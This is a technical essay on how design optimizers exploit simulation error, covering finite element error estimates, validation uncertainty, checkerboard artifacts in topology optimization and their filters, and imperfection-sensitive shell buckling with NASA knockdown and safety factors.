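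The theorem still limits the error for each design, but the limit is tighter for some designs than for others. Pimanov and Oseledets give a bound on the squared error that shrinks as h^(2s), where h is the cell size and s measures how smooth the true solution is. Halving the cell size cuts this bound to a quarter when s = 1, but by only 13 per cent when s = 0.1. If two solid cells touch only at a corner, s can get arbitrarily close to zero as the material around them becomes a poorer conductor. The checkerboards mentioned earlier have many such corners. So even with linear physics and a proof of convergence, the uniform error on a practical grid can be large.

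Maxwell's equations have similar guarantees. Lax's equivalence theorem applies to well-posed linear problems that evolve in time. It states that a scheme whose equations approach the true ones as the grid is refined will converge to the true solution if and only if it is stable, meaning that errors do not grow without limit. The standard time-domain scheme for light, on cubic cells of width h, is stable when the time step is shorter than h/(c√3), where c is the speed of light. In a steady calculation at one wavelength, the error in the field is A⁻¹ times the error the grid makes in the equations. In the one-cell example from the first section, A is 0.5 for the ordinary design and 0.01 for the design near resonance, so the grid's error is multiplied by 2 in the first and by 100 in the second. A grid that is adequate for the ordinary design can therefore be much too coarse for the one near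 resonance.

These a priori bounds involve the unknown true solution, so they rarely give a number. An a posteriori estimate uses the computed solution instead. For elasticity, the engineer measures how far the forces inside each element are from balancing (R) and how much the force jumps at each edge between elements (J). Apart from a similar term for the loaded boundary, the bound is

‖u − u_h‖² ≤ C × [sum of h²‖R‖² over elements + sum of h‖J‖² over edges],

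where C does not depend on the solution. Engineers often do not know C exactly, but they can still use the sums to see where a mesh is too coarse.

Nayak, P and rowthu (2026), in *Assessing Finite Element Choice in Structural Topology Optimization*, used this estimator to compare element types. For a cantilever beam modeled as a solid block, the estimate was 5.43 with 2,560 square elements and 1.92 with 2,304 linear triangles. They excluded the optimized structures to get a stable comparison, because thin members and boundaries between solid and void made the estimate very large early in the search. The reported values therefore give little information about accuracy on the designs the optimizer returned.

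They also take the triangles' lower compliance as a sign of stiffer designs. But each compliance was computed with the elements used in that optimization, and a low value can also mean a large error. Quadratic triangles, which can represent more ways of bending, gave 28.8, while the same number of linear triangles gave 26.8. Evaluating all the finished designs on one fine mesh would show how much of the difference is real.

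### Comparing the simulator with experiments

*Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) makes the usual distinction between verifying a code, which can be done with manufactured solutions, and validating it, which requires experimental data. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for verification and validation, including V&V 10 for solid mechanics, revised in 2019, and V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer, first issued in 2009.

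V&V 20 starts from the difference E between the simulated value S and the measured value D. Part of this difference may come from the grid, from uncertain inputs such as a material's stiffness, or from the measurement itself. If the three uncertainties are independent, they combine as

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²),

and the error in the physics probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val. Engineers estimate u_input by rerunning the simulation with inputs varied over their plausible ranges.

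In the grid example, the simulated value was 1.00375, with a numerical uncertainty of 0.0047. If the inputs contribute an uncertainty of 0.010 and the measurement 0.012, u_val is about 0.016. If the experiment gives 0.960, E is 0.044, and the simulator almost certainly overestimates. If the experiment gives 0.995, E is only 0.009, and the error in the physics could be anywhere from −0.008 to 0.025. That result is consistent with perfect physics, but also with a 2.5 per cent overestimate that an optimizer might enlarge. Agreement within uncertainty is weak evidence of accuracy unless the uncertainty is small, because a less precise experiment makes agreement easier to reach.

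When inputs and measurements both vary, engineers can compare whole distributions. The area metric is the area between the cumulative distribution curves of the simulated and measured values. This area is 0.02 whether every simulated value is 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low, so an engineer who plans to optimize should also record the sign of the error.

In *Simulation Verification and Validation*, Roy and Oberkampf say that simulation has joined theory and experiment as a way to predict how engineered systems behave. Their framework, set out in a textbook that reached its second edition in 2025, combines uncertain inputs, numerical error and uncertainty about the equations into one range for a prediction. For an optimized design, uncertainty about the equations is the hardest of the three to estimate, because the estimate has to come from experiments on other designs.

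### When the optimizer leaves the tested designs

The validation domain is the range of designs and conditions that the experiments cover. Engineers choose shapes for these experiments because they are standard, easy to build or already well measured, but an optimizer's search can move far from them. Engineers can rarely cover the whole search range in advance. With ten design variables, testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take 1,024 experiments.

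Wu and colleagues validated their flow code on a turbine blade and on the NACA 0012, a standard symmetric wing section. Computed and measured pressures on the wing section agreed well at Mach 0.15 (15 per cent of the speed of sound) and zero angle of attack. They then optimized the section at an angle of 1 degree, which produced an asymmetric shape with more than twice the lift at almost the same drag. In another case they raised the speed to Mach 0.8, where a shock wave forms, and left friction out of the equations to isolate the shock. The optimizer reduced the entropy generated by the shock by more than 55 per cent. Both gains were calculated with the flow code. The measurements at Mach 0.15 support the code's treatment of ordinary low-speed flow, but they can't test its treatment of shocks because no shocks formed at that speed.

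Repeating the numerical checks on the finished design is much cheaper than an experiment. In *Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries* (2019), the optimizer used a frequency-domain solver with 40-nanometre cells, about eleven per wavelength of infrared light in silicon. The designers then re-simulated the final devices with a commercial time-domain program. The two programs use different numerical methods, so they are unlikely to have the same error.

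Chen, Christiansen and colleagues (2024), in *Validation and characterization of algorithms and software for photonics inverse design*, published six test problems for this kind of check, several of them checked with independent software. They included finished designs because an irregular optimized structure has no exact solution to compare with, and because two correct optimizers may find different structures. Given the same structure, any solver of Maxwell's equations should get the same answer up to its grid error. Engineers can also check results against theoretical limits, such as the 100 per cent ceiling on the light a device can convert. Despite the paper's title, engineers would call these checks verification rather than validation, because all the programs solve the same equations for idealized materials, and agreement between them can't show that the equations fit a fabricated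 device.

Pimanov and Oseledets repeated the grid study on optimized designs and found that a finer grid changed the ranking. They optimized the layout of a heat conductor on a grid with 64 cells per side and evaluated the resulting designs on one with 512. The thermal compliance of a design with checkerboards rose 15 per cent, from 4.57 on the coarse grid to 5.25 on the fine one (both × 10⁻⁵, where lower is better). The compliance of another design rose from 4.63 to 4.76. The checkerboard design was about 1 per cent better on the coarse grid but 10 per cent worse on the fine one.

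Pimanov and Oseledets produced the second design by adding a multiple of the a posteriori error estimate to the compliance that the optimizer minimized. This is the pessimistic score of the previous section, with the computed estimate as u(x). The extra term nearly doubles the computation in each step, and the sum is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true compliance only if the design has no problem corners and the multiplier is large enough. They chose the multiplier by trying a range of values. Above about 0.6, the finished designs had essentially no problem corners, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

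To repeat validation at the optimum, engineers have to build the optimized design and measure it, as Piggott and colleagues did with their light splitter. If they also build and measure the starting design, they can check the predicted improvement, since errors common to both designs cancel when the two are compared.

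## Stiff structures and the checkerboard error

Topology optimization decides where to put material in a part and where to leave holes. The engineer fixes the supports, the loads and the amount of material, and divides the available space into a grid of small cells. The optimizer then fills some cells and leaves others empty to make the structure as stiff as possible, which means minimizing its compliance. Bendsøe and Kikuchi introduced the method in 1988, and Nayak and colleagues say a 99-line program by Sigmund later did much to spread it.

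The simulator solves the equations of small-strain linear elasticity, in which displacements are proportional to loads. The calculation involves no contact, friction or time steps. Yet early programs returned parts with large checkerboard patches of solid and empty cells, and calculated that these patches were very stiff. In reality, the patches would barely hold together because their solid squares meet only at the corners.

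### Why a checkerboard looks half as stiff as solid material

Rahmatalla and Swan (2004) write in *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation* that the most common programs use square elements with a node at each corner and treat the material as uniform within each element. Díaz and Sigmund explained the error in 1995 by calculating how stiff a checkerboard appears when it can deform only in the ways such elements allow.

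Suppose an endless checkerboard is under an even pull. Its nodes move apart evenly, and because the pattern repeats, they can make only one other kind of movement, in which every second node shifts relative to its neighbours. Within a cell, this shift moves the two corners on one diagonal together and leaves the other two behind. The strains it causes average to zero over the cell, so the shift adds energy without relieving any of the stretching. The computed strain is therefore the same everywhere, in solid and empty cells alike. If solid material has stiffness E and empty cells have none, the patch appears to have stiffness

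½ × E + ½ × 0 = 0.5E.

The true stiffness of the checkerboard is zero, because a corner has no area and any force through it would cause unlimited local deformation. Most programs give empty cells a tiny stiffness to keep the equations solvable, so the true value becomes small instead of zero. For heat conduction, the conductivity of a fine checkerboard is exactly the geometric mean of its two materials' conductivities. With conductivities of 1 and 0.001, that is about 0.03, but four-node elements again give 0.5.

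Nine-node elements have extra nodes along their edges and in the middle, so they can represent some of the deformation around the corners. Díaz and Sigmund's value for them was 0.172E, which is much better but still far from zero.

### How a gradient method gets there

Gradient methods need a score that changes smoothly, so most programs let each cell have a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The usual scheme, SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization), gives a cell of density ρ a stiffness of ρ^p × E. Papadopoulos (2022), in *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem*, gives p = 3 as a typical choice. At p = 3, a half-dense cell uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness, which pushes the optimizer towards cells that are fully solid or fully empty.

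The same penalty rewards checkerboards. Start with a patch in which every cell has density 0.5, then raise alternate cells by d and lower the others by d. The amount of material stays the same. Since four-node elements keep the strain uniform, the computed stiffness is the average over the two kinds of cell:

½(0.5 + d)³E + ½(0.5 − d)³E = (0.125 + 1.5d²)E.

The stiffness rises smoothly from 0.125E for the even patch to 0.5E for the full checkerboard, so a gradient method can reach the checkerboard from any slight unevenness in the densities.

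When the load pulls in only one direction, a real structure can match the checkerboard's false stiffness, because parallel strips that fill half the area have a stiffness of 0.5E along their length. When the load acts in two directions, the optimizer has to divide the real material between them. With a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, the best physically possible arrangement of half-dense material is about 1.3 times as compliant as the simulated checkerboard in pure shear, and 1.9 times as compliant under equal tension in both directions. Checkerboards should therefore appear mainly where stresses act in more than one direction. This fits *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013), which found them in the high-shear region of a cantilever beam.

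### An error that always favours the optimizer

The checkerboard is an extreme case of a general bias toward overestimating stiffness. As the previous section showed, the computed compliance of a structure under fixed loads is never higher than the exact value. This guarantee requires elements that fit together without gaps and exact integration of their energy. It doesn't hold for some commercial elements, which use reduced integration to make them less stiff.

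A one-sided error is dangerous for an optimizer that wants stiffness, because every mistake improves the score. But it also gives the engineer a useful check. The regret is at most e(chosen) − e(best), and here e(best) cannot be negative, so

regret ≤ e(chosen).

An engineer can estimate e(chosen) by recomputing the finished design on a finer mesh, without examining any other design. In the heat-conduction example from the previous section, a finer grid raised the compliance of the checkerboard design by 0.68. If the optimizer had found the lowest computed compliance, no design on the original grid could have been better by much more than 0.68. The design without checkerboards was better by 0.49.

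It takes many refinements to reveal the full error, however. Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator*, took another checkerboarded heat conductor and halved the element size four times without changing the design. The computed compliance rose from 0.0762 to 0.0860, 0.0922, 0.0966 and finally 0.1003, an increase of 32 per cent, and had not levelled off. Richardson extrapolation from the last three values gives an order of only about 0.25 and a limit near 0.12, more than 50 per cent above the original value. Even this limit is doubtful, because the observed order was still falling. A single refinement would have revealed less than half of the eventual increase.

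### Mesh dependence and one-node hinges

Early programs also gave different designs on different grids. A finer grid often produced a structure with more and thinner bars, rather than the same structure in more detail. Rahmatalla and Swan saw this in a beam six times as long as it was high, where each refinement added slender members.

Mesh dependence comes from the equations themselves, not from numerical error, because finer structures can be stiffer. For a fixed amount of material, dividing thick bars into many thin ones often lowers the compliance, and the equations set no minimum size. The problem as stated therefore has no best design, only an endless series of finer ones. More accurate elements can't fix this, so the engineer has to restrict the designs, which is reasonable because no factory can make infinitely thin bars.

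One-node hinges appear in compliant mechanisms, which are one-piece devices that move by bending instead of turning on pivots. Optimization favors parts that transmit force but turn easily relative to each other. Two solid cells that touch at a corner share one node, and in the simulation that node carries force while letting the cells turn almost freely. A physical corner contact couldn't carry the force. Adding enough material to make the joint hold also makes it resist turning, so the mechanism moves less than predicted.

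Changing the cells to a honeycomb prevents both hinges and checkerboards, because any two cells that touch share a whole edge. Karnath (2025) notes that polygonal meshes of this general kind show no checkerboards and cannot form single-node connections. These meshes do not stop the bars from becoming thinner as the grid is refined.

### Better elements, filters and minimum sizes

The most direct cure for checkerboards is a more accurate element. Rahmatalla and Swan report that a stability analysis by Jog and Haber found eight- and nine-node elements stable, but that several groups, including Jog and Haber, still saw mild checkerboards with them. The figures above suggest that this happens because, with p = 3, a checkerboard at 0.172E is still stiffer than an even half-dense patch at 0.125E.

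Rahmatalla and Swan instead kept the four-node elements and assigned densities to the nodes, which made density continuous across element edges. This ruled out checkerboards, but on a coarse grid of 60 by 10 elements the optimizer produced layers and isolated islands of material that were hard to interpret. These faded on finer grids. Limiting the total perimeter of the material removed them even on the coarse grid, and also stopped the bars from multiplying.

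Filters are now the usual remedy. A density filter replaces each cell's density with a weighted average over the cells within a radius R, and computes stiffness from that average. A checkerboard in the design variables becomes an almost even grey with density 0.5 and stiffness 0.125E, so it no longer offers an advantage. Averaging over the radius also prevents very fine detail. *STORX* (2026), an open-source design program, uses such a filter, partly because it is simple and takes little computation.

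Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, tested a density filter with a fixed radius R of 0.015 on a beam with half its space filled. On a grid of 60 by 20 elements, the filter was smaller than an element and had no effect. The design contained checkerboards and had a compliance of 223.4. On a 150 by 50 grid, the checkerboards were gone and the compliance was 232.5. On a 195 by 65 grid, the compliance was 224.5. Bourdin attributes the low value on the coarsest grid to false stiffness. This is probably right, but the numbers alone are weak evidence for it, because refinement raises compliance by removing false stiffness and lowers it by allowing better shapes.

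A drawback of filters is that they can increase the computed compliance. When Bourdin raised R to 0.05 on the 150 by 50 grid, compliance rose by 21 per cent, from 232.5 to 281.7. Part of this increase reflects the loss of fine detail, and part comes from the filter blurring the edges of each bar into weak grey material that the finished part wouldn't contain. Stankiewicz, Dev and Steinmann (2026), in *Deblurring structural edges in variable thickness topology optimization via density-gradient-informed projection*, describe this blurring as inherent to the filters.

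Engineers sharpen the edges by projection, which turns filtered densities above a threshold into solid and the rest into void. But a single threshold can undo the minimum size. If a narrow bar's filtered density peaks at 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 leaves a thin solid thread along its centre. *A topology optimisation framework to design test specimens for one-shot identification* (2025) found that such threads tended to break early in testing. To prevent this, it used a robust formulation, which also considers slightly thinner and thicker versions of each design. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) generates these versions with thresholds of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The thread vanishes at 0.6, so a design that depends on it loses its stiffness in the thinner version, and the optimizer has to widen the bar. The robust formulation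 also discourages one-node hinges.

The error penalty described in the previous section does not restrict which designs are allowed. In Pimanov and Oseledets's test on a mesh of 32,768 triangles, ordinary SIMP produced checkerboards, while the penalized version produced tree-like conductors. They support the penalty with experiments but do not prove that the designs converge as the mesh is refined.

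### Which cures have proofs

Bourdin proved that the density-filtered problem has at least one best design, and that some sequence of best designs on ever finer grids converges to such a design. The unfiltered densities, however, converge only weakly. Weak convergence requires only that averages over regions converge. As a checkerboard gets finer, its averages approach those of an even grey, so it converges weakly to grey even though every cell remains fully solid or empty. Bourdin's result therefore did not rule out checkerboards in the unfiltered densities.

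Papadopoulos closed this gap by proving that, for every isolated local optimum of the exact problem, some sequence of local optima on finer and finer grids converges strongly to it, meaning that the total cell-by-cell difference from that optimum goes to zero. Designs with a persistent checkerboard can't converge in this sense. The proof covers density filters and penalties on steep changes in density. It shows that good designs exist on fine enough grids, but doesn't establish how fine the grid must be or guarantee that an optimizer will find them.

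Solutions have also been proved to exist when the design's perimeter is limited. *A well-posed restriction-type formulation for topology optimization* proves existence for a filter followed by a sharp threshold, and discusses a convergent finite element scheme free of checkerboards.

The theoretical support for the oldest filter, Sigmund's, is less clear. It averages the gradient instead of the density, and was a practical fix without a proof. In *Filters*, a page about his research, Bourdin says the gradients in his proven method are exactly those of Sigmund's filter, but in his 2001 paper he claims only some similarities. Papadopoulos leaves out gradient filtering because it does not fit his framework. Engineers who use it rely mainly on its long record of good results.

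### Optimized beams in the laboratory

Proofs about grids don't show whether the equations fit a manufactured part, and tests on printed beams have given mixed results. *Experimental Investigation of Topology-Optimized Beams With Isotropic and Anisotropic Base Material Assumptions* used a printer that lays down melted plastic in lines, which can make a part stiffer in some directions than in others. The experimenters measured the stiffness of the printed material, then designed some beams as if it were equally stiff in every direction and others using the measured differences. In three-point bending tests, the beams based on the simpler assumption performed 1.8 to 2.0 per cent better on average at the design load. The more realistic material model therefore did not produce stiffer beams, perhaps because its extra accuracy affected all the competing designs about equally. The difference may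 instead be within the scatter of the tests.

Printing has made a larger difference in other tests. The path of the print head changed the measured compliance of optimized ABS plastic beams by up to 22 per cent. An optimized beam made by selective laser melting was less stiff than its simulation predicted. Grid error could explain this, but so could small printing defects or a material softer than the engineer assumed.

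A preliminary comparison of nylon beams came closer to measuring regret, because it compared optimized designs with real alternatives. The six topology-optimized beams were less stiff for their weight than beams filled with a cellular pattern. The two groups came from different kinds of commercial design software, so the result doesn't show that an error in the elastic simulation caused the difference. A design can be close to optimal under one program's restrictions and still be worse than a design those restrictions exclude.

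None of these tests measured a checkerboard as the simulator represents it, with solid squares joined at mathematical points. A printer would either fuse the corners into small bridges or leave the squares separate. A filtered design avoids this problem, but it may still contain slender bars under compression. *Towards end-to-end optimization in multimaterial 3D printing* (2026) warns that these bars can buckle, which small-strain linear elasticity cannot predict no matter how fine the grid is.

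## Thin shells, imperfections and the use of margins

A slender part under compression can suddenly bend sideways at a load far below the one that would crush it. Engineers call this buckling, and it often limits how much load the thin shell of a rocket body or storage tank can carry. The usual calculation assumes the shell is perfectly shaped. Even a correct solution of its equations can overestimate the strength of a real shell several times over.

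The calculation looks for the load at which a slight sideways deflection no longer springs back. Each pattern of deflection that can appear in this way is a buckling mode, and the perfect structure buckles in the mode with the lowest load. For a metal cylinder squeezed along its axis, with radius r, wall thickness t and material stiffness E, the lowest load corresponds to a stress of about 0.605Et/r. Multiplying by the cross-sectional area of the wall, 2πrt, gives a total load of about

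3.8Et².

An aluminium can with a wall 0.1 millimetres thick should therefore support about 270 kilograms.

Real cylinders buckle at loads well below those the formula predicts. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) reports that some early test cylinders buckled at 10 per cent of the theoretical load, and that results varied widely between nominally identical cylinders. In *Buckling of Shells*, Bushnell (1981) notes that the shortfall grows as the wall gets thinner relative to the radius. He takes this as a clue that dents and bulges are the cause, since those left by any given manufacturing method are deeper relative to the wall in a thinner shell.

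Shallow dents matter because a thin wall resists compression in its own plane but bends easily. The load stores energy by compressing the wall, and a buckle releases that energy into bending. A cylinder also has many buckling modes with almost the same critical load, and their waves are short compared with the radius, so almost any small dent partly matches one. Engineers use the term "imperfection sensitivity" for this strong effect of small flaws on the collapse load. The false gain here comes from simulating a shell without the flaws that the built one has.

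### Koiter's power laws

In 1945 the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how the collapse load depends on the size of the flaw. Let s be the load as a fraction of the perfect shell's buckling load. Let w₀ be the depth of an initial dent in the shape of the buckling mode and w the extra deflection under load, both measured in wall thicknesses. Linear theory gives

w = s·w₀ / (1 − s).

The dent is twice its original depth at half the buckling load and ten times its original depth at 90 per cent. The light field in the first section's one-cell example grew in the same way near resonance. But in linear theory the dented shell still reaches the full buckling load.

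Koiter's theory includes the loss of stiffness as the deflection grows. For a structure that weakens equally whichever way it deflects, a simple version is

(1 − s)w − c·w³ = s·w₀,

where c measures how quickly the structure weakens. At a fixed load, the left-hand side rises with w to a peak and then falls. Once s·w₀ exceeds the peak, no nearby equilibrium remains and the shell collapses. Working out the height of the peak gives the collapse condition

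(1 − s)^(3/2) = 2.6 × √c × w₀ × s,

and for small dents the lost strength is therefore about

1 − s ≈ 1.9 × c^(1/3) × w₀^(2/3).

With c = 1, a dent one hundredth as deep as the wall is thick reduces the strength by 8 per cent, and a dent one tenth as deep reduces it by 32 per cent. For a dent as deep as the wall is thick, the formula gives a loss of 75 per cent, but it is no longer reliable at that depth. For small dents, the loss grows as the two-thirds power of the depth, so strength falls fastest when the dent is shallowest. For structures that weaken when deflected in one direction but not the other, the loss grows as the square root of the flaw's size, which is even more damaging when flaws are small.

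Sensitivity to imperfections varies between structures. Bushnell (2011), in *Imperfection Sensitivity*, puts plain cylinders under axial load and spheres under external pressure among the most sensitive shells. Cylinders with stiffening ribs are usually less sensitive, because their buckles are larger and less like small dents. Flat plates are hardly sensitive, because they keep carrying load after they buckle. Bushnell includes a photograph of a glider in a tight turn with visible buckles in its wing skin. The wings remain safe because the spars inside them take over the load.

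### How optimization brings failure modes together

In *Optimization as a Generator of Structural Instability* (1972), the British engineer Michael Thompson argued that optimization tends to make structures more sensitive to imperfections. For example, a square tube with a fixed amount of wall material can bend as a whole, or its flat sides can ripple. Making the tube 10 per cent wider raises the load at which it bends by 21 per cent, but it also makes the sides wider and thinner, which lowers the load at which they ripple by 32 per cent. If the tube's strength is the lower of these two loads, the optimizer will adjust the width until they are equal.

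When a column's flanges would ripple at the same load that would bend the whole column, each kind of buckling makes the other worse. Bushnell describes van der Neut's analysis of a column with two load-bearing flanges. Rippling reduces a flange's stiffness against further compression to about 41 per cent of its original value, which makes the column less resistant to bending. Flanges that are slightly wavy from the start lose stiffness gradually, before they reach the rippling load. This hardly matters if the column would bend at a much lower load, but if the two loads are equal, the flanges have already softened as the column approaches its bending load, and it collapses before reaching it.

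Thompson and Lewis optimized the same column in 1972 with waviness included. According to Bushnell, the highest achievable load fell steeply as the waviness increased. When the waviness was small, the best column had a bending load somewhat lower than its rippling load. Thompson, Tulk and Walker later tested stiffened panels made of epoxy plastic. They froze ripples into each panel by heating it, loading it and letting it cool. The panels designed to buckle in both ways at the same load were the most sensitive to these ripples.

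Optimization can also raise sensitivity by making a structure more slender. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, model a column as a rigid bar on a spring that softens as it turns. Simple optimization sets the column's width and material strength so that buckling and crushing occur at the same load. In the version of the model that ignores the effect of compression on bending strength, a lean of one millimetre per metre reduces an optimized column's capacity by about 14 per cent if its length is 10 times its width, and by about 20 per cent if its length is 20 times its width. When Kouhia and colleagues minimized sensitivity as well as cost, the result was a thicker column made of the weakest material allowed.

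Thompson's argument describes a tendency, with exceptions. Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, repeat the warning about naive optimization but also present an optimized dome of bars that is less sensitive to imperfections than a non-optimal one. High sensitivity also does not always lead to a poor choice of design. Bushnell reports that Crawford and Hedgepeth studied lattice columns and sandwich panels with wavy members and found no great penalty for making the failure loads equal. In such cases the predicted strength is too high, so the engineer still has to hold some load in reserve, but the regret is small because the alternatives lose strength too.

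An optimized shell can also buckle below its required load without any imperfections. Bushnell describes a cylinder 2.54 metres long and 1.27 metres in radius, with T-shaped rings inside, which had to withstand an external pressure of 12.55 megapascals at the lowest possible weight. The optimizer used simple formulas for each way the shell or its rings could buckle, and four of these limits were active at the design it returned. In a more detailed calculation, still for a perfect shell, the design buckled at 11.35 megapascals, almost 10 per cent below the requirement.

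The formulas treated the parts as if they were joined by hinges, an assumption that Bushnell says a designer might reasonably expect to be conservative. In the detailed calculation, the shell and rings deformed together in a pattern with five waves around the circumference. A model of intermediate detail, which kept the shape of the rings' cross-sections fixed, gave a lowest pressure of 12.92 megapascals, so an engineer who checked the design with that model would have approved it.

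### NASA's knockdown factors

Since theory could not supply a safe load, engineers multiplied the theoretical load by a knockdown factor chosen to lie below nearly all test results. NASA published a standard set in 1965 and revised it in 1968. For a plain cylinder under axial compression, the factor is

γ = 1 − 0.901 × (1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = √(r/t) / 16.

For a thin cylinder compressed along its axis, the knockdown factor (the fraction of the theoretical buckling load that designers count on) is 0.58 when the radius is 100 times the wall thickness and 0.22 when it is 1,000 times. The theoretical load grows with the square of the thickness, so at a ratio of 1,000 the wall has to be about 2.1 times as thick as a perfect shell would need.

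Engineers used the guidelines successfully for the Space Shuttle's boosters and external tank, but NASA now considers them too conservative for many modern shells. The factors come from tests of cylinders made by outdated methods. Simulations have also improved, and when engineers enter a finished shell's measured shape, supports and loading into a nonlinear simulation, the predicted buckling load is generally within 5 per cent of the test result.

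That accuracy does not carry over directly to optimization, because nobody can measure the dents in a shell that does not yet exist. NASA notes that real dents usually look different from the buckling-mode shapes engineers often assume. The pattern typical of a manufacturing method is a better guide. Large cylinders assembled from curved panels, for example, tend to have waves that match the number of panels. If the optimizer changes the number of panels or how they join, it may also change the pattern the engineer is relying on.

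NASA's 2020 revision keeps the empirical factors and adds methods for calculating them from detailed simulations. To check such simulations, NASA has been testing large modern cylinders. *Buckling Test and Analysis of the 8-Foot-Diameter Sandwich Composite Cylinder Test Article* reports on one from December 2017. New factors take time to reach practice. Eberlein (2019), who worked with the NASA project, notes that engineers were still using the 50-year-old guidelines to design launch vehicles.

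A test can also overestimate strength if its conditions differ from those in use. Bushnell describes how engineers tested curved panels to find the strength of a rocket's payload cover. The panels failed at loads well above those predicted for the full cover. Clamps at their ends had suppressed the kind of buckling the engineers wanted to study, so the panels crumpled near a clamp instead. A margin based on those results would have been too small.

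### Safety factors and failure probabilities

A knockdown factor corrects for one known cause of error. Engineers also apply a safety factor, the ratio of required strength to the largest expected load, to cover everything else. US aviation rules require a factor of 1.5 for aircraft, according to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, while various spacecraft have used 1.4. In a review for the US Air Force, Muller and Schmid trace the history of these two values and the 1.25 used for missiles.

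The safety factors grew out of design practice. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, report that designers in the 1920s and early 1930s set loads for three flight attitudes and spread them over the wing without considering aerodynamics. A common account links the value of 1.5 to the aluminium alloys of the 1930s, which broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which they began to deform permanently. A wing that stayed just below permanent deformation in its hardest expected manoeuvre would therefore break at about 1.5 times that load.

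A safety factor of 1.5 is too small to cover the error in the predicted buckling load of a thin cylinder. If an engineer divided the perfect-shell load by 1.5 but left out the knockdown factor, a cylinder with a radius 1,000 times its wall thickness could collapse at a third of the load it was designed to carry.

How large a safety factor should be depends on how uncertain the load and the strength are. The engineering blog post *Factors of safety* (2025) represents the two as bell curves, with failure possible where they overlap. Wider curves must be further apart to keep the overlap small. The load on a water tank is easy to predict, so the post argues that a smaller factor can be enough. But the strength has to be predictable too. Bushnell describes a 38-metre steel water tower in Belgium that collapsed in 1972 while being filled for the first time. The collapse began when the conical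 part of the tank buckled locally.

Reliability-based design replaces the fixed factor with a cap on the probability of failure. Suppose strength averages 1.5 times the mean load, and that strength and load vary independently with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.20 in units of the mean load. The difference between them averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25. The reliability index is the average difference divided by its standard deviation:

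β = 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.0.

If load and strength are both normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of about 2.3 per cent. For a load as predictable as that on a water tank, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the index rises to 3.2 and the probability falls to about 0.08 per cent. The safety factor is 1.5 in both cases, but failure is nearly 30 times as likely in the first.

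An optimizer can use the failure probability directly, for instance by searching for the lightest structure with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures*, published in 1989, did this for a column resting on an elastic foundation. It treated the flaws in the column's shape as random and assumed a correlation between flaws at different points. Including these flaws changed the optimal design significantly.

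### Designing for the worst imperfection

Robust optimization does without probabilities. The engineer lists the variations that the design must tolerate and looks for the design with the best worst case. If R(x, u) is the performance of design x under variation u, and U is the set of variations, the problem is to

maximize over x the minimum over u in U of R(x, u).

Suppose shell A would carry 100 units if perfect and has c = 1 in Koiter's formula, while shell B would carry 85 and has c = 0.1. An optimizer that considers only perfect shells picks A. With dents one tenth as deep as the wall is thick, A carries 68 and B carries 71, so a robust optimizer that allows for such dents picks B. The first optimizer overestimated A's strength by 32 units, but the dented A carries only 3 units less than the dented B.

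Applying the same knockdown factor to both designs would not have changed the choice, because multiplying both loads by 0.65 leaves A ahead, 65 to 55. NASA's factor falls as the ratio of radius to thickness rises, so it penalizes very thin walls. It does not penalize other features that an optimizer might change.

The result also depends on which variations the engineer includes. If the largest dent is only a hundredth of the wall thickness, A carries 92 and B carries 82, so A is the right choice. Allowing for very large flaws makes structures needlessly heavy. Researchers once hoped to set a safe design load by calculating the lowest load that a cylinder could carry after buckling. Bushnell says they dropped the idea because the calculated loads were too low to be useful, except for the thinnest shells.

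The shape of a flaw matters as much as its size. Ohsaki and Ikeda describe methods that first search for the most damaging imperfection of a given size and then optimize the structure against it. This takes more computation than testing a few dents chosen in advance, but a design gains no advantage from resisting only those dents. Engineers use related methods for photonic devices that may be made slightly too large or too small, wings that must work at several speeds, and designs scored by a surrogate of uncertain accuracy.

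### What happens to a margin under optimization

Ordinary designs often contain unplanned reserves of strength. If the rules require a strength of 1.5 times the mean load, an engineer who rounds up to the next standard plate thickness may end up with 1.7. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, the failure probability is then about 0.26 per cent. An optimizer that can choose any thickness reduces the strength to exactly 1.5, which still satisfies the rules but raises the failure probability to 2.3 per cent, nearly nine times as high.

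Making several failure modes coincide also removes spare strength. A conventional structure often has one weakest mode and strength to spare in the others. Suppose that an optimized structure has four modes, as in Bushnell's ring-stiffened cylinder, each with an average strength of 1.5 times the mean load. If the four strengths vary independently but face the same load, the chance that at least one mode fails is about 6.4 per cent. Interaction between the modes, which this figure leaves out, would raise it further.

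A margin that the engineer writes into the problem lasts better, because the optimizer has to satisfy it. If the 12.55 megapascals required of Bushnell's cylinder had included a safety factor of 1.25, the expected pressure in service would have been 10.04. A perfect shell that buckles at 11.35 would still have had 13 per cent to spare, although the error in the formulas would have used up almost half of the margin. The optimizer preserves only the margin that the simulator predicts, so the real margin is smaller whenever the simulator overestimates the strength of the chosen design.

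A margin based on tests of ordinary designs may be too small for optimized ones. Composite cylinders, made from layers of fibres, show how this could happen. By reordering the layers, designers can double a cylinder's theoretical buckling load compared with a laminate that is equally stiff in all directions. NASA cites studies in which the best arrangements for buckling load were also more sensitive to imperfections. In 1981 Bushnell saw little reason to use different knockdown factors for composite cylinders under axial load than for metal ones. If the factor ignores the order of the layers, an optimized cylinder's design load rises in proportion to its theoretical load, with no reduction for the extra sensitivity.

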